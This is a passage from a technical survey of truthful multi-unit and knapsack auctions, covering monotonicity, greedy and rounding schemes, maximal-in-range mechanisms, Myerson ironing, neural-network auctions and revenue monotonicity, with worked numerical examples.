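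The other winners don't change either. The bids accepted before Ann's the first time left room for hers, so they all still fit if the seller accepts hers earlier. Any bid that was rejected for lack of units still doesn't fit, because at least as many units are gone when the seller reaches it.

However, greedy rules don't satisfy rival monotonicity. Suppose that, with ten units for sale, Bo bids 72 for six units, Ann 55 for five and Cy 50 for five. These bids are 12, 11 and 10 per unit, so Bo wins, and the four units left are too few for Ann or Cy. If Ann raises her bid to 65, or 13 per unit, she ranks first and wins. The five units left are too few for Bo but enough for Cy, who now wins with the same bid as before.

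A greedy rule can also do very badly. In the first example, ranking by value per unit gives a total value of 2 when 10 is possible. Ranking by total value gets the 10, but if ten bidders each offer 9 for a single unit and one offers 10 for all ten, it gets 10 instead of 90.

### Taking the better of two results

Mu'alem and Nisan run both greedy rules and keep the result with the higher total. This always achieves at least half of the best possible total.

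To see why, we can accept bids in order of value per unit until one doesn't fit. (If every bid fits, the result is optimal.) The accepted bids and the one that didn't fit together ask for more than $K$ units and have the highest values per unit, so their total value is at least that of any set that fits. Either the accepted bids or the bid that didn't fit must therefore be worth at least half of the best total. The first greedy rule gets at least the value of the accepted bids. The second gets at least the value of the bid that didn't fit, because it starts with the highest bid.

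| Ten units for sale | Ranked by value per unit | Ranked by total value | Better of the two | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for one unit, 10 for ten | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten bids of 9 for one unit, 10 for ten | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 61 for six units, two bids of 50 for five | 61 | 61 | 61 | 100 |

In the first row, Bo wins all ten units and pays 2, because with any bid above 2 the second greedy rule would still choose him and give the better total. In the last row, both rules accept the bid of 61 first, which leaves too few units for either of the other bids. With more units, the loss in similar examples can get arbitrarily close to half the value.

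Choosing whichever of two monotone rules gives the higher total value does not always produce a monotone rule. Mu'alem and Nisan point out that monotonicity can fail when both are copies of their XOR rule, in which a losing bidder's report can determine which rival wins. Suppose Bo bids 30 and Cy bids 90. Under rule 1, Ann wins with any bid of at least 40. Under rule 2, Bo wins if Ann bids less than 50, Cy wins if she bids from 50 up to 100, and Ann wins if she bids 100 or more. When Ann bids 45, rule 1 gives a total of 45 and rule 2 gives 30, so the seller uses rule 1 and Ann wins. When she raises her bid to 60, rule 1 gives 60 but rule 2 gives 90, so the seller uses rule 2 and Ann loses to Cy.

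The problem arises because Ann's higher bid improved the result of a rule under which she was losing. Mu'alem and Nisan prevent this by requiring rules to be *bitonic*. As a bidder raises its bid, the total value must never rise while the bidder is losing and never fall while it is winning. Greedy rules meet this condition because a losing bid does not affect their result, and raising a winning bid leaves the set of winners unchanged and increases the total by the same amount.

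Suppose the seller compares two bitonic rules and uses the one with the higher total. Ann wins because the seller uses rule 1, and then she raises her bid. Rule 1 still selects her, and its total hasn't fallen. If rule 2 now selects her too, she wins whichever rule the seller uses. If rule 2 doesn't select her now, it didn't before, so its total hasn't risen, and the seller keeps using rule 1 as long as ties always go the same way. The combined rule is also bitonic, so the seller can combine any number of rules. For example, Mu'alem and Nisan show that choosing the best set of at most $k$ bids is bitonic, so the seller can add this limited search to the comparison.

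The argument assumes that the seller knows which goods each bidder wants. If bidders must report this too, a greedy rule is still truthful when asking for more goods never improves a bidder's rank. Running two rules and keeping the better outcome may not be truthful, as another of Mu'alem and Nisan's examples shows. There are five different goods, $a$ to $e$. Bidder 1 values $a$ at 6, and its rivals bid 5 for $b$ and $c$, 7 for $c$, $d$ and $e$, and 12 for all five. Ranking by value per item accepts bidder 1 and the bid of 5, for a total of 11, so the seller chooses the single bid of 12 instead. If bidder 1 asks for both $a$ and $b$, it blocks the bid of 5, so the bid of 7 is accepted and the total rises to 13. Bidder 1 then wins and pays 5 for a good it values at 6.

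### Several lots in a row

*Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (Chekuri and Gamzu, 2009) shows that using even a bitonic rule repeatedly can break monotonicity. Suppose there are two lots of four units each, and each bidder needs all its units from the same lot. The seller fills the first lot with the better of the two greedy rules, then fills the second in the same way from the remaining bids. The bids in the paper's example, scaled to whole numbers, are two bids of 11 for two units each, one of 15 for three units, one of 5 for one unit, and two of 19 for four units each.

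The first lot goes to the two bids of 11, for a total of 22, and the second to the bids of 15 and 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the bidder who offered 5 raises its bid to 6. That bid now has the highest value per unit, so the first greedy rule starts with it, adds one bid of 11, and has no room for another. The total is 17, so the seller gives the first lot to a bid of 19 instead. The same thing happens with the second lot, and the bidder who raised its bid gets nothing.

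Chekuri and Gamzu fix this with a condition they call *loser-independence*, which says that if a losing bidder raises its bid, either it becomes a winner or the outcome stays the same. Suppose every step is monotone and loser-independent, and a bidder who wins in the second lot raises its bid. It then either wins in the first lot or leaves that lot's outcome unchanged. If the outcome is unchanged, the bidder faces the same competition for the second lot as before, so it still wins there. The monotonicity of the whole auction therefore depends on how each step treats a losing bidder's rivals.

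### Branching and linear programming

A seller may want to choose between two rules based on the bids. Mu'alem and Nisan prove that "if the condition holds, use rule 1, otherwise use rule 2" is monotone when both rules are monotone and the condition is *aligned* with rule 1. The condition is aligned if, whenever it holds, it still holds after a bidder who wins under rule 1 raises its bid or a bidder who loses under rule 1 lowers its bid.

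The second part matters when a bidder wins under rule 2 and then raises its bid enough to make the condition true. The bidder must then win under rule 1, because if it lost, the condition would also have been true at its old bid and the seller would not have been using rule 2. Testing whether the sum of the bids is even isn't aligned with the rule that selects the highest bid, because a winner's higher bid can make the sum odd.

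Mu'alem and Nisan use this construction with *linear programming*, a fast method for problems in which the seller may accept fractions of bids. Let $x_j$ between 0 and 1 be the accepted fraction of bid $j$. The seller maximises $\sum_j x_j v_j$ subject to $\sum_j x_j q_j \le K$, and then accepts only the bids with $x_j = 1$. If bidder $j$'s value rises from $v$ to $v'$ and its fraction changes from $x$ to $x'$, adding the two conditions for optimality gives

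$$(v' - v)(x' - x) \ge 0,$$

by the same argument as for the efficient seller. The fraction never falls, so a bid accepted in full stays accepted.

In the first ten-unit example, the linear program accepts all of Ann's bid and nine tenths of Bo's, for a total of 11. Dropping Bo's bid would leave a total of 2. The combined rule therefore accepts only the highest bid if the linear program's total is less than twice that bid, and otherwise accepts every bid that the linear program accepts in full. Here 11 is less than twice Bo's bid of 10, so Bo gets the ten units. This rule achieves at least half of the best total, because the linear program accepts at most one bid in part. For $m$ types of good, Mu'alem and Nisan replace "twice" with "$m + 1$ times" and achieve at least $1/(m + 1)$ of the best total.

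### Rounding without losing monotonicity

Computer scientists could already get as close to the optimum as they liked by rounding the bids. If all bids are multiples of some amount $\delta$, the seller can fill in a table that gives, for each possible total value, the smallest number of units needed to reach it. The table is small when the bids are small multiples of $\delta$. Rounding $n$ bids down to multiples of $\delta$ loses at most $n\delta$. If $v_{\max}$ is the highest bid, setting $\delta = \epsilon v_{\max}/n$ keeps the loss below a fraction $\epsilon$ of the best total value. The running time is polynomial in the number of bidders, the number of digits of $K$ and $1/\epsilon$, which makes this method a *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme* (FPTAS).

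If $\delta$ is fixed in advance, the rule is monotone, because a higher bid never rounds to a lower number. But the scheme computes $\delta$ from the highest bid, so the highest bidder can change how the seller rounds the other bids. Suppose there are ten units for sale and $\delta$ is a tenth of the highest bid.

| Bidder | Units wanted | Bid | Multiples of $\delta$ when Ann bids 100 | Multiples of $\delta$ when Ann bids 101 |
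|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 100 or 101 | 10 | 10 |
| Bo | 5 | 62 | 6 | 6 |
| Cy | 5 | 52 | 5 | 5 |
| Di | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ed | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

When Ann bids 100, the rounded bids from her, Di and Ed total 12 multiples of $\delta$, against 11 for Bo and Cy, so Ann wins. When she bids 101, $\delta$ rises from 10 to 10.1, and the bids from Di and Ed round to zero. Her group's total falls to 10 multiples, so she loses to Bo and Cy.

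In *Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design*, Briest, Krysta and Vöcking (2011) solved this problem with a general method for building monotone schemes. For knapsack auctions, the seller in effect tries every rounding from a list that doesn't depend on the bids and keeps the result with the highest rounded total. In the version Chekuri and Gamzu set out, rounding number $k$ cuts every bid above $2^k$ down to $2^k$, then rounds to multiples of $\epsilon 2^k/n$.

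Each rounding on its own gives a bitonic rule, so taking the best of them is monotone. The list is infinite, but only about $\log(n/\epsilon)$ of the roundings matter. If $2^k$ is very large, every bid rounds to zero. If $2^k$ is very small, the cut-off makes all the bids together worth less than the highest bid. The highest bid determines which roundings the seller needs to try, but the omitted roundings could never have won, so leaving them out doesn't change the result. In the example, if the seller compared roundings of 10 and 10.1 whichever of her two bids Ann made, her group would have a rounded total of 120 and Bo and Cy at most 111.1, so Ann would win with either bid.

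Babaioff, Dobzinski and Ron (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings*, found a simpler scheme that uses only one rounding and gives the highest bidder a bonus. They set $\delta$ to the largest power of 4 below $\epsilon v_{\max}/(3n)$, and add $2n\delta$ to the highest bid after rounding. If a winner raises its bid enough to increase $\delta$ to $\delta'$, then $\delta'$ is at least $4\delta$. The bonus then adds at least $2n(\delta' - \delta) \geq 1.5n\delta'$ to the total of the set that was winning, while coarser rounding subtracts at most $n\delta'$. Sets without this bidder gain nothing, because every multiple of $\delta'$ is also a multiple of $\delta$, so coarser rounding can only lower their bids. The bidder therefore still wins. Rounding and the bonus together reduce the total value by at most $3n\delta$, which is less than $\epsilon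 v_{\max}$.

Babaioff and colleagues extend the scheme to bidders who want several units, provided that each bidder's possible lists of marginal values can all be ranked, with a higher list at least as high for every unit. Ann met this condition when only the scale of her values was private. Babaioff and colleagues call the condition single crossing and show that it holds exactly when every monotone rule has truthful payments.

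Rounding total values can break the ranking. Suppose a bidder's marginal values rise from (9, 2) to (10, 2). Its totals for one and two units rise from 9 and 11 to 10 and 12. Rounded down to multiples of 10, the totals go from 0 and 10 to 10 and 10, so the second unit's marginal value appears to fall from 10 to 0. Babaioff and colleagues instead round each marginal value separately, which preserves the ranking.

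They also show that requiring monotonicity can make fast algorithms perform much worse on goals other than total value. For an artificial objective with two such bidders, a fast algorithm achieves at least half of the best score, and a slow truthful auction achieves the best score. But under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no fast truthful auction guarantees any positive fraction of the best score.

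### Bidders with any values

When bidders can have any list of marginal values, even own monotonicity isn't enough for truthfulness. Dobzinski and Nisan avoid having to check a stronger condition by limiting the allocations the seller considers. In their *maximal-in-range* method, the seller fixes a set of allocations before seeing any reports, chooses the best one in that set, and charges Vickrey's payments calculated within it. This is an affine maximiser with equal weights and no bonuses, so it is truthful. Nisan and Ronen had already proved that, apart from ties, these are the only algorithms that Vickrey-style payments make truthful.

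For $n$ bidders and $K$ units, the auction has three steps:

1. Divide the units into $n^2$ equal lots of $\lfloor K/n^2 \rfloor$ units, plus one lot with whatever is left over.
2. Find the best way to hand out whole lots, by working out the highest total the first $i$ bidders can get from $q$ lots, for each $i$ and $q$ in turn.
3. Charge Vickrey's payments, counting only allocations of whole lots.

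With three bidders and 900 units, for instance, the seller has to consider only nine lots of 100 units each. The number of steps depends on the number of bidders and hardly at all on the number of units.

The result is always worth at least half of the best total. In the best division without lots, let $j$ be the bidder who gets the most units, which is at least $K/n$. If $j$'s units are worth at least half of the total, the seller can reach the bound by giving $j$ everything, which is possible with whole lots. Otherwise, the seller can take $j$'s units away and round everyone else up to whole lots. This needs at most $n \times K/n^2 = K/n$ extra units, which $j$'s units cover. The others keep at least what they had, which was worth more than half of the total.

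No fast maximal-in-range auction can guarantee more than half of the maximum total value for general values. Suppose there are two bidders and the seller's set leaves out the division that gives $s$ units to the first and $K - s$ to the second. If the first bidder values $s$ or more units at 1 and anything less at 0, and the second does the same with $K - s$, the missing division has a total value of 2 and every other division has at most 1. To guarantee more than half, the set must therefore include every division of all $K$ units, so the seller has to solve the original problem exactly. This requires bidders to communicate an amount of information that grows in proportion to $K$, not to its number of digits.

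The method does better when values are restricted. If two quantities are never worth more together than separately, it gets arbitrarily close to three quarters of the best total, which is nearly the most it can achieve for such values. If each bidder submits a short list of quantities and prices, it can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. For every group of up to $t$ bidders, the seller tries giving them quantities from their lists and allocating the remaining units in lots. This achieves at least $1 - 1/(t+1)$ of the optimum. But guaranteeing 90% requires $t = 9$, so the number of groups to try grows like $n^9$. Dobzinski and Nisan prove that no auction with Vickrey-style payments can avoid such a steep increase in computation unless P = NP, meaning that all problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve.

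Auctions outside this family, such as Triage auctions, don't make the problem easier. Dobzinski and Nisan showed that a deterministic, truthful, scalable auction can't guarantee more than half of the best total value without solving a problem that can be as hard as finding the efficient division.

### Lotteries over auctions

Randomisation can get past one half. In *Black-Box Randomized Reductions in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Dughmi and Roughgarden (2014) prove that if a problem of maximising total value can be written as packing and has an FPTAS, it also has a randomised FPTAS in which honesty maximises a bidder's expected utility. Their method makes small random changes to the problem.

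*A universally-truthful approximation scheme for multi-unit auctions* (Vöcking, 2019) chooses a deterministic truthful auction at random, so honest bidding is best whatever the draw. For any fixed $\epsilon$, the scheme achieves $1 - \epsilon$ of the best total value in polynomial time. The auctions it draws from use Vickrey's payments in an unusual way and are not affine maximisers. A deterministic auction must meet its guarantee for every set of values, whereas a randomised one can do badly in some draws if it does well in others.

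Vöcking's scheme isn't an FPTAS, because its running time need not be polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. Randomisation isn't needed for single-crossing bidders. Babaioff and colleagues describe settings with such bidders as the richest known in 2023 in which deterministic truthful auctions do as well as randomised ones.

### Proving monotonicity by machine

Each algorithm so far needed its own proof. Lapets and Levin (2007), in *Restricted Truthful Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms*, noticed that several of Mu'alem and Nisan's auctions amount to taking the best of some simple building blocks. A computer that can check the blocks and how they are combined can prove that the whole auction is truthful.

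Lapets, Levin and Parkes (2008) developed this idea into two small programming languages in *A Typed Language for Truthful One-Dimensional Mechanism Design*. Programs in the first language sell a single item by comparing pairs of bids and then naming a winner. For each bidder, the checker finds the set of bids that win. In the program "if bid 1 is at least bid 2, bidder 1 wins, otherwise bidder 2 wins", bidder 1 wins with any bid from $v_2$ upwards. If someone swaps the two winners by mistake, bidder 1 wins only with bids below $v_2$. A program is monotone exactly when every bidder's set is empty or a single interval with no upper end, so the checker accepts all the monotone programs in this language and no others.

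This test becomes slow in a richer language, because a condition with $k$ choices of the larger of two bids can require up to $2^k$ separate cases. The second language therefore uses *types*, which label the kind of result each part of a program produces. An outcome can be independent of the bids, bitonic or merely monotone. The operation that takes the better of two outcomes accepts only bitonic ones and produces a bitonic one. Conditions in if-statements can't depend on the bids, which rules out the test for an even sum. The checker needs only one pass through the program.

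In exchange for this speed, the checker rejects some monotone programs. It rejects the correct version of the two-bidder program above because the condition compares bids, but it accepts the same auction written as "take the better of giving the item to bidder 1 and giving it to bidder 2". Some monotone programs can't be rewritten to pass, such as one that compares the bids of bidders 1 and 2 to decide whether bidder 3 or bidder 4 wins. Lapets and colleagues handle simple cases like this by letting the second language include any program that passes the first language's test.

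Garg (2026) uses AI models in *EconCSLib* to translate whole research papers into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The library includes a partial version of the paper by Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, with machine-checked proofs about greedy auctions and critical values. The paper's results on computational hardness are still missing because Lean's libraries don't yet cover enough of that theory. Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the paper's claim. Garg therefore provides a short file of definitions and theorems for each paper, which people and AI models can compare with the original without reading the proofs.

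## Revenue-maximising allocation and the repair of non-monotone rules

A seller who wants to maximise revenue may turn down the bidder who values a unit most. Suppose Ann and Bo compete for one unit, and the seller knows only that Ann's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and Bo's anything from 0 to 50. If Ann's value is 60 and Bo's is 40, the rule that earns the most on average gives the unit to Bo. The seller ranks bidders by virtual value instead of value, and this ranking isn't always monotone in a bidder's value.

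### Virtual values

A single bidder has a value of 14, 20 or 30, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. At a price of 30, the seller earns 12 on average. Cutting the price to 20 adds 20 × 0.1 = 2 from sales when the value is 20, but loses 10 × 0.4 = 4 when the value is 30. The net change is −2, or −20 per unit of added sale probability. Cutting the price again to 14 adds 14 × 0.5 = 7 from sales when the value is 14 and loses 6 × 0.5 = 3 when the value is higher. The net change is 4, or 8 per unit of added sale probability.

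These rates are the virtual values of 20 and 14. In general, if the possible values are $\theta_1 < \theta_2 < \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the virtual value of $\theta_r$ is

$$\varphi_r = \theta_r - (\theta_{r+1} - \theta_r)\,\frac{p_{r+1} + p_{r+2} + \dots}{p_r}.$$

The highest value, 30, has no deduction, so its virtual value is also 30. For a continuous distribution $F$ with density $f$, the formula becomes $\varphi(v) = v - (1 - F(v))/f(v)$. Ann's virtual value in the opening example is $2v - 100$, or 20 when her value is 60. Bo's is $2v - 50$, or 30 when his value is 40.

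Myerson showed that when values are independent and bidders with the lowest values gain nothing, a truthful auction's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winners. A seller therefore wants to give each unit to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and to keep the unit if every virtual value is negative. Bulow and Roberts (1989) describe this as essentially the same problem as that of a monopolist who can charge different prices in different markets. Each bidder corresponds to a market, and the bidder's virtual value is the marginal revenue from selling there a little more often.

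### Ironing

Now let Ann and Bo both have values of 14, 20 or 30 with the probabilities above. If both values are 14, both virtual values are 8, and the seller might give the unit to Ann. But if Ann's value rises to 20, her virtual value falls to −20 and she loses the unit to Bo. This violates own monotonicity, so no payments can make the rule truthful.

Myerson's remedy, *ironing*, replaces the virtual values of 14 and 20 with their average, weighted by probability:

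$$\frac{0.5 \times 8 + 0.1 \times (-20)}{0.6} \approx 3.3.$$

| Value | Probability | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.5 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.1 | −20 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 30 | 30 |

The seller would like to serve a bidder with value 14 more often than one with value 20, but a monotone rule cannot do this. The seller's best option is to serve them equally often, and then only their average virtual value matters.

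With ironed values, a bidder with a value of 30 ranks first, and the seller settles all other cases in a fixed order. One such auction offers the unit to Bo at 30 and, if he declines, to Ann at 14. It earns 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 14 = 20.4 on average, compared with 17.1 for a second-price auction with no minimum price. Ranking bidders by their original virtual values would earn 22 if they reported honestly, but they would not. The need for monotonicity costs the seller 1.6. It also reduces total value, because Ann can get the unit at 14 when Bo values it at 20.

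### Several units

When there are $K$ units and each bidder wants one, the seller gives them to the bidders with the $K$ highest non-negative ironed virtual values, and each winner pays its critical value. If all bidders have the same distribution and virtual values rise with values, bidders rank the same by virtual value as by value. The optimal auction then sells to the highest bids above a minimum price, and each winner pays the highest losing bid or the minimum, whichever is higher. *Procurement with Downward Sloping Demand* (2005) finds that when a buyer faces symmetric sellers with one unit each, a uniform price equal to the lowest rejected offer is optimal if the buyer also sets a reserve price for each quantity.

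The ironed ranking with fixed tie-breaking satisfies both own monotonicity and rival monotonicity. With independent values, Ann's report changes only her own virtual value, so a higher report never moves her down the ranking.

Eric Maskin and John Riley extended the theory of optimal auctions to the multi-unit case in 1989, as Nautz (1995) notes. The calculation is simplest when one private number $t$ determines a bidder's whole list of marginal values. If the $k$-th unit is worth $v_k(t)$, its virtual value is

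$$v_k(t) - \frac{1 - F(t)}{f(t)}\,v_k'(t).$$

The derivative appears because selling a $k$-th unit to a bidder with a low $t$ forces the seller to leave more utility to bidders with a higher $t$, and this extra utility depends on how fast the unit's value grows with $t$.

For example, suppose there are two units, and each bidder values a first unit at $t$ and a second at $t - 30$, with $t$ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The deduction is then $100 - t$ for either unit. If $t$ is 80 for Ann and 55 for Bo, her virtual values are 60 and 30 and his are 10 and −20, so Ann gets both units. An efficient seller would give them one each, because Bo values a first unit at 55 and Ann values a second at 50.

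Both claims about monotonicity still hold if the virtual values rise with $t$ and fall from one unit to the next, because the seller then picks the $K$ highest virtual values from decreasing lists, just as the efficient seller does with values.

When each buyer has several private values, there is no such simple ranking, even with only one buyer. A fixed price is always optimal for selling one object to one buyer, but the best way to sell two may involve lotteries. *Selling Two Identical Objects* (2020) gives conditions under which the seller doesn't need lotteries when the units are identical and the buyer's marginal values diminish.

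### If bidders can't exaggerate

A seller might hope to avoid ironing if bidders could understate their values but not overstate them, perhaps because they had to document what they could pay. In the single-bidder example, consider a rule that sells at values of 14 and 30 but not at 20. Based on the virtual values, its revenue appears to be 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 30 = 16, more than the 14 from a fixed price of 14.

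But a bidder at 20 could claim 14 and gain 6. To prevent this, the seller would have to pay that bidder 6 for getting nothing. A bidder at 30 could also claim 14, so the seller can't charge that bidder more than 14. Revenue is then 0.5 × 14 − 0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 = 12, which is less than the fixed price earns.

Yoon (2026), in *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*, proves that when bidders for one object have independent values from finite lists, a seller who has to deter only understatement can't earn more than one who has to deter overstatement as well. When a bidder can understate, its utility has to grow at least as fast as the largest allocation at any lower value would require. Serving a middle value less often therefore doesn't reduce what the seller must leave to bidders with higher values. Moore proved the result for a single bidder in 1984 and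 left the case of many bidders open.

In *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers*, Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) independently prove a similar result for identical units and continuous distributions. Their result also covers other restrictions on bidders, such as being unable to risk a loss. In the proof, they repair non-monotone rules by moving outcomes between bids. In one example with two units, buyer 1's value per unit is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. The rule gives this buyer 1.2 units on average for a bid below 1.9, but only one for a higher bid.

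The repair gives buyer 1's bids below 1.1 the outcomes that used to follow bids above 1.9, and all other bids the outcomes that used to follow bids below 1.9. Each group of outcomes is as likely as before, so nothing changes for buyer 2, and no outcome needs more units than the seller has. New payments for buyer 1 then make truthful bidding optimal for buyer 1 without reducing the seller's expected revenue.

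### Repairs for consumer surplus

The result changes if the seller wants to maximise *consumer surplus*, the bidders' total value minus their payments. Restrictions on bidders can then increase this surplus, and some useful rules are not monotone. Berzack and colleagues study bidders who can't go into debt, even temporarily, while an auction delivers units over time.

Suppose a bidder who values each unit at 10 gets three units for 8 each, and a bidder who values each unit at 12 gets two units, paying 11 with the first and nothing for the second. The bidder at 10 gains 6. It would gain 9 by claiming 12, but it can't do so because paying 11 for a first unit worth 10 would leave it 1 in debt. The bidder at 12 gains 13, and would gain only 12 by claiming 10. Both bidders therefore report their values truthfully, although the one with the higher value gets fewer units.

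Berzack and colleagues repair all such violations at once. If bidders at any higher value get fewer units than a bidder does, they cut that bidder's allocation to the smallest number given at any higher value. The bidder at 10 drops from three units to two. Each bidder then pays only for its first unit, at a price equal to the lowest value that wins the same number of units. If bidders below 10 get nothing, the bidders at 10 and 12 each pay 10 in total for two units. The bidder at 10 now gains 10 instead of 6, and the bidder at 12 gains 14 instead of 13.

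Losing a unit doesn't hurt the lower bidder because that unit was overpriced. It had to add at least 12 to the payment, or the bidder at 12 would have claimed 10. The repair is also always feasible, since nobody gets more units than before. (With continuous values, the seller has to raise the payments very slightly to deal with bidders exactly at a threshold.)

*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) also repairs allocations in a proof about consumer surplus, but it does so by averaging them within blocks of values. For the rule that sells at 14 and 30 but not at 20, averaging would give bidders at 14 and 20 a five-sixths chance each of getting a unit, while taking the minimum would give them nothing. Averaging keeps the expected number of units sold the same, but taking the minimum can leave units unsold.

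### Learned auctions for correlated bidders

Ironing relies on independent values. If values are correlated, Ann's report changes what the seller believes about Bo, which changes his virtual value. Her own virtual value can then rise but end up below his. With three or more bidders whose values are correlated, even approximating the best deterministic truthful auction is NP-hard.

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, train a small neural network to allocate the item. It has two hidden layers of 20 nodes, takes the bids as inputs, and produces a score for each bidder and one for keeping the item. The item goes to the bidder with the highest score, or stays with the seller if keeping it scores highest. The network learns to choose the bidder with the highest *marginal profit*, a version of the virtual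 value that is never negative. This target is rarely monotone, but its violations are usually small, and a small network tends to smooth them out.

The network's scores are made up of linear pieces, so a *mixed-integer program* (an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables) can check every possible bid exactly. For each pair of bidders, the program searches for the largest increase in the winner's bid that would give the item to the other bidder. Further programs check whether raising the winner's bid could leave the item unsold. If no increase makes a winner lose the item, the network is monotone, and charging critical values makes the auction truthful.

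Any violations the check finds are added to the training examples with a penalty. If some remain, a second program finds the highest bid at which the winner would lose, given the other bids, and the winner must pay at least that much or receive nothing. A bidder therefore wins only if it would also win with every higher bid. This is the same repair as giving each value the smallest allocation that any higher value receives. It guarantees truthfulness but can reduce revenue. In the example with values of 14, 20 and 30, only the sale at 30 would remain, which earns 12 instead of 14. Raising a price further never breaks monotonicity, so the seller can also do this if it increases expected revenue.

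Guo and colleagues compare revenue with the expected highest marginal profit, an upper bound that truthful auctions usually can't reach. With two bidders, their auctions fall short of it by 0.26% on average, compared with 4.2% for a second-price auction with the best minimum price. With five bidders, the gaps are 0.87% and 2.4%.

For several units, they assume each bidder wants one and give the units to the bidders with the highest scores, provided those scores exceed the score for not selling. The check has to cover every set of winners that includes a given bidder and every set that excludes it. They test two units with three, four or five bidders, on ten random distributions for each number of bidders, and keep the best verified network from ten training runs. The average gap is 0.67%, compared with 5.1% for the baseline, in which the two highest bidders pay the third-highest bid or the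 best minimum price.

Three further tests use pairs of bidders from eBay, Ethereum and a US electricity market. The average gap is 2.0%, compared with 22% for the second-price auction. But the method requires the joint distribution of values, and the eBay distribution comes from only 13 auctions. The tests show how well the method optimises for a given distribution, but they don't test how well a seller could estimate one.

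Another approach is to build monotonicity into the network, with scores that rise with a bidder's own bid and fall with the others'. Guo and colleagues show that this can lose a third of the revenue. Suppose bidder 1's value is equally likely to be 1 or 0.5, and bidder 2's value is zero in the first case and slightly above zero in the second. The seller can charge bidder 1 its full value in each case and earn 0.75 on average, but this means lowering bidder 1's price when bidder 2 bids more. Rival monotonicity forbids that, because a higher bid from bidder 2 can never help bidder 1, so the seller earns barely more than 0.5.

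### Revenue can fall when a bidder's value rises

A monotone allocation doesn't guarantee that revenue rises with values. In the earlier example with two units, bidder A values the pair at 10, B and C want one unit each, and C values a unit at 3. Under Vickrey's payments, if B's value is 6, A wins and pays 9. If B's value is 10, B and C win, but revenue falls to 7 because B pays 7 and C pays nothing.

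| B's value | Winners | A pays | B pays | C pays | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | 9 | – | – | 9 |
| 8 | B and C | – | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | B and C | – | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | B and C | – | 7 | 0 | 7 |

B's allocation is monotone throughout. Revenue falls because B and C have to outbid A together, so the more B offers, the less C has to pay.

This can't happen when everyone's marginal values diminish. Let $T$ be the highest total value with all $n$ bidders, and $T_{-i}$ the highest total without bidder $i$. Adding up Vickrey's payments gives

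$$\text{revenue} = \sum_i T_{-i} - (n-1)\,T.$$

If one of Ann's winning marginal values rises slightly, $T$ rises by the same amount, which by itself lowers revenue by $n - 1$ times that amount. But a bid among the $K$ highest stays there when a rival leaves, so each of the $n - 1$ totals that leave out one of Ann's rivals also rises by that amount, and revenue doesn't fall. A rise in a losing value leaves $T$ unchanged and can't lower any of the other totals. In the example with A, this argument fails because B's bid of 9 wins when C is present but loses to A when C leaves.

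Adding a bidder has the same effect as raising its values from zero. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, one bidder offers \$2 billion for a pair of licences, and two others each offer \$2 billion for a single licence. Vickrey's auction gives the licences to the two single-licence bidders, who pay nothing. If either of these two were absent, the auction would raise \$2 billion.

Rastegari, Condon and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Revenue monotonicity in deterministic, dominant-strategy combinatorial auctions*, ask whether another truthful auction could ensure that adding a bidder never lowers revenue when bidders want known bundles of goods. Selling everything as one lot ensures this, but it can give a bidder goods it has no use for. They prove that no deterministic truthful auction can ensure it if losers pay nothing, any bidder can win by bidding enough, and the seller doesn't withhold or waste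 a good that a losing bidder values highly enough. They also report that some randomised truthful auctions can.

### When the best possible revenue falls

If a seller knows that values have risen and can change the auction in response, the best possible revenue never falls, provided each bidder's private information is a single number. *On Revenue Monotonicity in Combinatorial Auctions* (2017) shows this for any restriction on which bidders can win together, including the case of $K$ units with unit demand.

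Hart and Reny showed in 2015 that with two different goods and one buyer, the best possible revenue can fall when the buyer's values become more likely to be high. As their earlier example showed, a buyer whose values for both goods rise can switch to the cheaper one. For some distributions, the seller can maximise revenue only with a price list that allows this. Moving a little probability from lower values at which the buyer pays more to higher values at which the buyer pays less then reduces the best possible revenue. *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (2026) notes that in one of Hart and Reny's examples, the buyer's values for the goods are independent.

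Ben Moshe and colleagues ask how much revenue a seller loses by using only mechanisms in which a buyer with higher values never pays less. With $k$ goods, such a mechanism earns at most $k$ times what the seller would get by pricing each good separately. The best possible revenue can be arbitrarily many times larger than this bound, so the seller can lose nearly all of it under the restriction.

They also consider mechanisms in which a buyer with higher values never gets less of any good. This condition implies that a buyer with higher values never pays less, but the reverse isn't true. If each good costs 1 and both cost 4, a buyer whose values rise from (1, 1.5) to (3, 2) switches from the second good to the first but still pays 1. Mechanisms that meet the stronger condition earn at most on the order of $\log k$ times the revenue from separate prices.

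When identical units are sold from a price list without lotteries, a buyer whose marginal values all rise never buys fewer units, ties aside. More units never cost less, so the buyer never pays less and revenue can't fall.

This argument can fail when the seller offers lotteries. Suppose a buyer can pay 40 for a one-half chance of two units, or 34 for an 80% chance of one. With marginal values of (60, 50), its expected gain is 15 from the first option and 14 from the second, so it chooses the first and pays 40. If its first value rises to 70, the expected gains become 20 and 22, so it switches to the second option and pays 34.

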